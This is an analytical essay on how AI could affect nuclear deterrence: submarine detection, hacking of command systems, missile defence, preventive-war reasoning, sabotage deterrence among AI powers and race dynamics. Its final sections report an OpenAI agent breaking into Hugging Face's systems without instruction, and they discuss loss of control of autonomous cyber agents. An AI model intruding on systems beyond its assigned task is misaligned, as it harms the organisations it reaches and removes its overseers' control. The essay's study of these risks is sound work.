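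AI may even help defenders more than attackers. A navy guarding waters near its own coast can leave sensors in place for years, check their readings against known ship movements and train its algorithms on the results. It can also broadcast imitation submarine sounds. For these reasons, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But the Cold War gives some reason for doubt. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

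### Hacking the command system

A cyberattack could prevent nuclear retaliation without destroying any missiles if it stopped the order to fire from reaching them. Ballistic missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so an attacker who could confuse a rival's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) for that long might strike the rival's forces before they moved. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technological change has made command systems in particular less survivable.

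AI has made this route more worrying in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved at finding them in practice. The Hugging Face incident in July showed that AI agents could break into a real company without being told to.

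Both pieces of evidence concern computers an attacker can reach and software it can study. They imply a greater danger to the ordinary computers around NC3, such as those of contractors, maintenance crews and a base's power supply, but they imply much less about a launch network that is not connected to the internet and runs code no outsider has seen. Some of this equipment is also very old. A US Air Force system for sending launch messages used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

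Age and isolation only partly protect nuclear systems from cyberattack. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. Flaws in old software can be hard to fix, and governments are replacing old systems with digital ones that have more in common with civilian technology.

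Redundancy helps more. If an order can travel by four independent routes and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of blocking each, the order still gets through 59 percent of the time. As with the launchers, this holds only if the routes fail independently, since one flaw in software that all four share could block them together. For this reason, Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to use different frequencies and software, and in some cases no digital technology at all.

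Testing is also a problem for the attacker, probably a worse one than with launchers. It cannot try its malware on the real network without appearing to begin a war, so it has to build a model from what it knows about the network, which is one of the rival's most closely guarded secrets. The malware may also need to stay hidden in the network for months while the defender's AI tools look for it. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to work after contact with Moscow was lost.

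A government that finds an intruder in its command network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to block them. Better AI hacking could therefore make leaders fear for their ability to retaliate well before it let anyone prevent retaliation.

### Missile defense and the Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a new American missile defense in January 2025, now called the Golden Dome. Its most disputed part is a fleet of satellites that would ram enemy missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads and decoys. AI could help such a system recognize a launch and assign an interceptor quickly. It might also help defenses that act later in the flight tell warheads from decoys, although rivals could disguise their missile tests to spoil the training data.

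*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calculates how large the fleet would have to be. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most are over the wrong part of the world. The number required depends heavily on the release time, the time between the enemy's launch and the firing of the interceptor. The paper considers release times of 45, 30 and an optimistic 15 seconds.

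A rough version of their calculation shows what AI could contribute. Russia's Topol, a road-mobile missile, burns for about 186 seconds. A release time of 45 seconds leaves an interceptor 141 seconds, enough to travel 564 kilometers at 4 kilometers per second. If AI cut the release time to 15 seconds, the interceptor could travel 684 kilometers. Each satellite could then cover a larger area, so the defender would need about a third fewer of them.

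But Russia could build missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that a burn time of 100 seconds was possible for a missile that gave up some payload. Against that missile, even the 15-second system reaches only 340 kilometers and needs four times as many satellites as it did against the Topol. (The calculation leaves out the size of the launch area and the time an interceptor takes to speed up.)

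A release time of 15 seconds also leaves, as Stein and colleagues put it, "functionally no decision time". The system might fire at a peaceful space launch. This would be a clear case of nominal control, although the weapon would destroy a rocket rather than a city.

Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth would need replacing each year. Fleets of that size are now plausible, since Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites. However, Russia and China could easily counter the interceptors by launching many missiles at once from a small area, or by delivering warheads by other means, such as the Poseidon torpedo.

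A missile defense that could never stop a full attack might still stop the missiles that survive a first strike. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, suppose a first strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile. Each missile then has a 1 percent chance of getting through, so the attacker has a 37 percent chance of escaping retaliation, the same as if the strike alone had been 99 percent effective. Moscow and Beijing therefore have reason to worry about a defense that would be useless against their forces at full strength.

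Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, builds a broader argument on this kind of combination. The longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that surveillance satellites, space-based defenses and better guidance all use known technology but are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. AI could change that by speeding up military research and making large structures in space much cheaper.

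This is the best argument that AI will upset the balance, because many of the technical replies depend on cost and time. Lalwani concedes that very fast AI progress could change the calculation. But a country would still have to build and launch thousands of satellites, and a rival would see this and have time to buy decoys or more missiles. Cheap satellites also don't solve the testing problem. Pimpale's scenario is most plausible if one country moves too fast for its rival to respond, and fear of such a lead could do harm even if no country gained one.

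### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, command links, bases or types of weapon. An attack meant only to win a conventional war can then damage nuclear forces too. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles, so a rival might want to blind them in a conventional war. The United States would lose part of its nuclear warning and could reasonably wonder whether a nuclear strike would follow. Similarly, China's DF-26 missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an American commander hunting the conventionally armed missiles would probably destroy some nuclear-armed ones too.

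The same thing can happen at sea. An American submarine looking for Chinese attack submarines may come across a missile submarine, whose crew cannot know that they were not the target. Stefanick quotes research by David Logan suggesting that the United States may have to give up some conventional advantage to limit this risk, for instance by restricting operations against Chinese missile submarines.

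Horowitz generally doubts that rapid conventional defeat would undermine nuclear deterrence, since war plans already allow for it, but treats command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces as a complication. AI could make this worse by speeding up the choice of targets. Software may rank a radio mast by its value to the enemy's air force without accounting for its use by a missile brigade, and a hurried officer may not check. This entanglement matters because it is dangerous even without a technological breakthrough. By hitting shared systems, an attacker that neither wants nor could carry out a disarming strike can still convince its rival that one has begun.

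Fetter and Sankaran note that large constellations in low orbit could replace the few big satellites that now provide strategic communications and early warning. A government that lost a dozen of several hundred satellites would not lose these services. However, militaries would also be more tempted to use such constellations for conventional war.

### Whose forces are most exposed

| | Main forces that rely on hiding | What helps an attacker | What protects them |
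|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines | Very little, once they are at sea | Tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean, and probably the quietest submarines in the world |
| Russia | Submarines and road-mobile launchers | Patrol areas close to home, and ports near US allies | Forests, a large country, defended waters and quieter new submarines |
| China | Road-mobile launchers and submarines | A smaller arsenal, shallow seas, and probably noisier submarines | Decoys, a large country, defended waters and improving submarines |

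The United States is less exposed than Russia or China. It keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines, and searching its patrol areas would take about ten times as long as searching theirs. Stefanick considers American submarines essentially invulnerable at sea. The American weaknesses are fixed silos and the satellites and radio links that NC3 depends on.

Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Russia's newest submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. Estimates of how quiet Chinese submarines are vary more. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than older Russian attack submarines, while one Chinese source rated it as quiet as an American class. A retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that even the Chinese submarines were not loud enough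 to find with high certainty once a crisis had begun.

China's main disadvantage is the size of its arsenal. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of each country's stockpile, about 215 Russian warheads would remain but only about 30 Chinese ones, some of them in storage. Thirty warheads could still kill millions of people, which ought to deter any sane government. But a Chinese planner could still feel that 30 is far too few, because a future Golden Dome might stop some of the missiles and others might never receive a launch order. China can respond by building more missiles, which it is doing, or by planning to launch on warning, which would make it more dependent on accurate warnings.

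## How a perceived lead in AI can create pressure to attack

Missiles and submarines take years to build, so a Chinese planner who fears that only 30 warheads would survive an attack has to act on a forecast of how good American AI will become. If the planner expects AI to leave China far weaker in ten years, a confrontation now may look better than one later, even though AI has not yet made any Chinese launcher easier to destroy. In Ellsberg's model, such a forecast raises C, the expected loss under peace, whether or not it is correct.

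Early in the nuclear age, some people considered attacking rivals before they could build nuclear arsenals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. They think the mere pursuit of a decisive AI breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". In the nuclear case, however, the United States attacked neither country, although at first neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

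### Four premises

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell later generalized it. War is costly, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A shift in power can prevent this because the state that is about to become stronger can offer generous terms today but can't commit to keep offering them once it no longer needs to.

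The argument for attacking a rival that seems to be pulling ahead in AI depends on four conditions. First, the expected shift in power must be large, because few governments would fight over a small one. Second, the shift must last, because a state can wait out a brief disadvantage. Third, the rising state must be unable to promise restraint credibly, as happens when no court or police force would hold it to its word. Fourth, an attack now could stop the shift with losses the attacker could bear.

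This can happen even if neither government is aggressive. The leaders of the rising state may intend to be generous, and their rivals may believe them, but nobody can guarantee what the leaders in office twenty years later will do.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. If governments believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to keep a rival from getting it. The danger is greatest when the rival cannot commit in advance to using AGI peacefully.

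*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists among AGI's potential benefits that it might help states make binding commitments. That would weaken the case for preventive war. But the fear that could lead to such a war comes before AGI exists, so this help could easily come too late.

### The argument in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much work each premise does. Two states dispute something worth 1 in the present and 10 over the whole future, and a war would give all 11 to the winner. One of the states is in decline. It has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now and a 20 percent chance later. War costs each side 10 percent of the prize, or 1.1. Fighting now is therefore worth

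0.5 × 11 − 1.1 = 4.4.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it today is the whole of the present prize, worth 1. Later, the rival has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is 20 percent of the prize minus the 10 percent cost. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + (0.2 − 0.1) × 10 = 2.

The declining state prefers to fight, even though its rival is offering everything it can today. Even if the rival were unusually generous and later gave up 30 percent, the most it could concede without preferring war itself, peace would be worth 4 to the declining state, slightly less than fighting.

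Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

| What changes | Fighting now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all four premises hold) | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| The decline has only a 10 percent chance of happening | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| The decline lasts for only a tenth of the future | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| The rival can bind itself to leave the state 40 percent later | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Victory prevents the decline only 40 percent of the time | 1.7 | 2.0 |
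| War costs 60 percent of the prize instead of 10 | −1.1 | 1.0 |

The last row crudely represents secure nuclear retaliation. In this example, peace becomes the better choice once war costs more than about 41 percent of the prize, so a second-strike capability can remove the incentive for preventive war even when the other premises hold.

The row for the chance of decline is less reassuring because the break-even point is only 20 percent. A 10 percent chance is too small to justify fighting, but a government could prefer war even if it thought its rival's AI lead would probably not lead to decline.

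These results depend heavily on how much the state values the future. If it valued the future only as much as the present, fighting would be worth 0.8 and peace up to 1.1. Talk of AI bringing permanent domination makes fighting look more attractive, because leaders who believe it think almost everything they value depends on what happens next.

### How far behind is China?

A government has to measure AI's effect on the balance of power to know whether a large and lasting shift is coming. Rendall and colleagues describe AI as "a technology that escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and expect different parties to reach different conclusions about that effect.

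Fearon also showed that such disagreement can cause a war even when no shift is coming. If war costs each side 10 percent of the prize and each government believes it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 55 percent, so no division can satisfy both.

By one measure, China is about three months behind the United States in AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, that open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew only because the count rises every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

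The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect proxy for the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so by this measure Amazon trailed a Chinese company. Chinese companies may also have better models that they have not released.

Other tests give different results. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind Raschka's data, also publishes a score on a different scale. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on that scale at its launch in October, ahead of three leading American models, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares them on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten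 on tests with unpublished questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public tests, deliberately or not.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a military. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi's weights.

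AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. He gave no figure and was defending American export controls at the time. He also said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy. This would be odd if China believed it was years behind, unless it expects Washington to cut off the supply anyway.

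Computing capacity is easier to measure than skill. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

A government can therefore find a measure of the AI lead that supports its fears. An American official who looks at model scores sees China only three months behind, while a Chinese official who looks at chips sees the United States years ahead, with seven times the computing capacity. Each could conclude that time favors the other side, which would give both a motive for preventive war even though at least one of them must be wrong.

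None of these figures measures military power. A benchmark score does not show whether a model could help find a submarine, and a three-month lead sounds far too short to matter to a navy. People who worry about short leads usually expect AI research to speed up once AI systems do all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this could fit a decade of progress into one year, which would make a three-month lead equal to 30 months of progress at today's speed. The biggest disagreement behind the argument is probably whether this acceleration will happen, and none of the published gaps can settle it.

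### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Public scores cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The real American lead could therefore be longer than three months, but nobody outside the companies knows how much longer.

The clearest recent example is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on December 5. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep online traffic secure. These flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not name the algorithms. They say the findings pose no immediate threat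 to the public. The findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics.

A foreign intelligence service that reads this statement learns that a capability exists, but not how large it is, how practical an attack would be, or how many months Washington has had to consider one. An officer whose job is to prepare for the worst will probably assume that an attack is practical enough and that Washington has had enough time to consider it. The statement is also somewhat reassuring. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently, so a third could too, and the companies themselves say that American laboratories are not the only ones. The remedy, new encryption, is also public, and a Chinese bank can adopt it as readily as an American one.

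Nothing in the statement suggests that the nuclear balance has shifted. The companies did not mention nuclear systems, and militaries often use their own encryption. But a rival cannot confirm that the balance is unchanged.

Nuclear tests were much easier to detect than a breakthrough in AI would be. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test with paper filters that collected radioactive particles from the air, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe America's nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. The essay predicts that nobody will have an equivalent of those filters when a country first builds superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

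Secrecy can lead a state to overestimate a rival's capabilities as well as to be surprised by them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Satellite photographs could not correct a similar mistake about an unreleased AI model.

According to the Modern War Institute essay, such uncertainty could cause arms racing and more aggressive spying, or it could reduce the incentive to strike first by making an attacker less sure of the result. The worked example suggests that the kind of uncertainty matters. Doubt about whether the decline is coming discourages an attack only if the chance of decline falls below 20 percent. Doubt about whether an attack would work is more effective at discouraging one, since attacking isn't worthwhile if victory has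 less than about a 47 percent chance of preventing the decline.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the temptation to attack as a source of stability. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state has little reason to make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model and go as far as striking data centers.

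Rivals might sabotage a leading AI project because they fear that it will succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy, or that its owner will lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that this may be the default regime, and adds attacks on the supply of AI chips as another form of sabotage.

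The case for MAIM rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger the pause, and no one could verify that the other side had stopped. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rivals could watch its compound by satellite, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

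Under mutual assured destruction, a government only has to refrain from attacking to avoid nuclear retaliation, and everybody can tell whether it has. MAIM, which is named after that doctrine, requires a government to refrain from a certain kind of research to avoid sabotage. If it doesn't, its rival must strike first, in peacetime, based on intelligence reports.

MAIM also depends on an attack being much less risky for the attacker than war. This is plausible, but it is a problem as well as a strength. Secure retaliation makes preventive war unattractive but leaves sabotage as the obvious option. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides may feel safer starting smaller conflicts because neither can win a nuclear war.

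### Seeing the bid and drawing the line

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires that each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

A large data center is easy to see, as Hendrycks and colleagues say of their imagined desert compound, but it is hard to see what its chips are computing. From above, a building used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, lists AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature among the common objections to such comparisons.

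Spies might warn a government of a rival's bid for dominance in AI. Hatz summarizes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet espionage had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with wartime security at the laboratories, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. If so, a government would probably learn of the bid in time to sabotage it, but would have less reason to, because it could copy the work instead.

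Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their data centers to some inspection. That would help, although the information that reassures a rival would also help it choose targets. In their account of MAIM, preparing cyberattacks on data centers is the easier part because it is a "tame" technical problem, whereas surveilling rival projects and defining escalation thresholds are "wicked" problems, which have no final solution.

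The red line is even harder to define. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They distinguish this from current practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If AI did 60 percent of a company's research one year, 80 percent the next and 95 percent the year after, a foreign government could not point to a single event that crossed the line. If it acted at 60 percent, it might be attacking ordinary business, but if it waited until 95 percent, it might be too late.

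A rival must also agree to a red line, or at least understand it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues believe the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing would probably see a line that froze today's ranking in AI in much the same way. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers can reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

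### Whether sabotage would work, and where it would stop

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they cite several critiques, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state could harden its projects until rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

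Sabotage also has to be timed well. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site. Destroying a data center after training would reduce how many copies could run, but it would not destroy the model. The saboteur therefore has to act before training ends, during a period of months that it may not be able to identify.

Successful sabotage may only delay a rival. If China set the leading American project back by three months, roughly the gap that Raschka found, the two countries would be about level. China would have to attack again as soon as the United States pulled ahead, against engineers who had studied the previous attack. Both countries are vulnerable under MAIM, but China is probably more so, because the United States has much more computing capacity in reserve and would have fewer sites to hit.

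To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states tell each other in advance how they would respond, and that they build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They deny that they are advocating attacks, which is fair, but a deterrent works only if the rival believes that the attack would come, so a state has to prepare the attack and be willing to carry it out.

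Rendall and colleagues think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it became evident that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely, though for a bad reason.

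Covert sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent. If the victim doesn't know who did it, or takes it for an accident, it won't learn which line it crossed. But if the saboteur claims responsibility, the victim's government will be under pressure to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that attacks that are hard to attribute raise the risk of escalation between great powers. Engineers might also make the opposite mistake in a tense month and take a software bug for an attack, since training runs fail for ordinary reasons.

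Some scholars would use deterrence to protect AI projects rather than restrain them. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggest credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. A government could adopt both policies, threatening to sabotage its rival's data centers and to punish sabotage of its own. If both governments did so, peace would depend on each believing the other's threat to sabotage but doubting its threat to retaliate, or the reverse.

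An attack on the chip supply would be the most dangerous option because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war, even if nobody attacks a data center.

MAIM explains persuasively why a government might want to sabotage a rival, but the case that it would bring stability is much less convincing, because sabotage is not guaranteed to work and neither side would know exactly what would trigger it.

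### If AI spreads slowly

Much of this danger disappears if AI changes the balance of power gradually. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. A country's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than whether it invented them. By contrast, everyone could see the effect of the atomic bomb immediately.

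Fearon is also skeptical that superintelligence would quickly overturn the balance, although others use his work to explain why a state might go to war over superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent planning. Skeptics of fast change add that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Militaries usually need years to field a new weapon, so a lead of three or even seven months could disappear before it produced any weapons.

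Powell's version of the argument implies that slow change also makes bargaining easier. In the worked example, the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50 percent to 20 percent in a single step, and any fall of more than 6 percentage points would have made it fight. If the same 30 points came in six steps of 5, and the rival made the largest possible concession each time, fighting would never be the better choice. However, real governments rarely concede everything they can, and the decline that Germany feared in 1914 was not sudden.

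Software is the main exception to slow diffusion. A spy agency could exploit a flaw in an encryption method within hours of discovering it, while its targets would need months to replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption standards until the first half of 2027. In this case the pressure would fall on the leader, which would have a reason to use the flaw early because its advantage would shrink with every system its rivals fixed.

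## How loss of control and misperception can feed each other

A government that thinks its lead is shrinking or gone can deploy its own AI sooner instead of attacking a rival. Doing so makes a loss of control more likely, and the government may be wrong about its lead. Loss of control and misperception can feed each other in at least three other ways. People may mistake an AI system acting on its own for a government's attack, or excuse a real attack as a malfunction. Rivals may stop believing the promises of a government that does not seem to control its systems. Sabotage meant to stop a rival's dangerous AI may look like the start of a war.

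### Fear of falling behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can lead developers to give up safety even though a disaster would hurt all of them. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

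Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has only added to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams, when they are more hostile, or when μ is low, meaning that cutting corners matters more than skill. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

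| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so the leader takes few precautions when a rival is close and can take all of them when it is far ahead. This gives some support to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed that China would not start a preventive war first and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal.

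The model assumes that whatever teams know is true, but a false belief can do more harm. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8. If it knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk. Overestimating a rival's AI progress, as in the Cold War "missile gap," could therefore cause a loss of control.

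Some American officials reason this way. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But the US government has sometimes slowed American AI companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

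The model also fits military deployment imperfectly. A military can add AI to one system at a time, with no finish line, and a faulty system may hurt its owner first. The country in second place still has its nuclear weapons, so a rival's lead is less frightening than in the model.

Horowitz thinks states with a secure ability to retaliate are less willing to take risks with AI, which suggests that states without it would be most tempted to automate their nuclear forces. Confidence in retaliation may be one reason senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks. Horowitz links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness, and thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting. Autocrats have a further motive, because automation removes the risk that someone who secretly opposes the regime will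 refuse an order.

Horowitz regards this as an empirical question that the coming years will help answer. We can't yet separate the possible causes, because the United States is a democracy with both strong conventional forces and secure submarines. If Horowitz is right, though, China's nuclear buildup could have the benefit of giving Beijing less reason to automate its command system, even as it alarmed Washington.

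### Whether racing makes sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is generally in no country's interest, even from a purely selfish point of view. They start with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept and revise them in three steps.

| Payoffs to one country | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
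| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which restraint is best if the rival also shows restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy by the third row. It is no longer strictly dominant there, but it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the last step, which assumes that cooperation will bring large benefits.

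Even in the bottom row, a government has to judge what its rival will do. If the rival races with probability r, restraint is worth 5(1 − r) on average and racing is worth 3 − 2r, so restraint is better only when r is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the two-thirds figure means little, but any stag hunt has such a threshold. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start to race, and the rival then has reason to do the same.

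They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race. That is a significant gap, because it is the situation Bessent described. They answer that no country is certain to race, and that a government can make its rival less likely to race by holding back.

The triple-risk paper by Rendall and colleagues considers the danger of losing control alongside two dangers familiar from older arms races, being overtaken and provoking a war. It argues convincingly that winning would be worthless to a country that then lost control of its AI. Its prediction that a race would encourage nuclear automation is less convincing. The main precedent it offers is the Soviet "dead hand", and the states it suggests might find automation appealing are weaker ones that are losing ground, not the two leaders in AI.

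They also find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements don't suggest it is trying to build it first. A secret Chinese program could look the same from outside, but their evidence is enough to show that "the Chinese won't pause" is a guess.

### Accident or attack?

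On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which language model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed there was "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

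Delangue had good reason to accept this, because the two companies worked together on the cleanup and OpenAI had little to gain from attacking a company like Hugging Face. A Chinese general who found an American AI agent in a command network would have no such cooperation and could not assume that the United States had little to gain from an attack.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyberweapons could plausibly lead to catastrophe, and that people who study AI risk or military ethics have neglected the danger of losing control of them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

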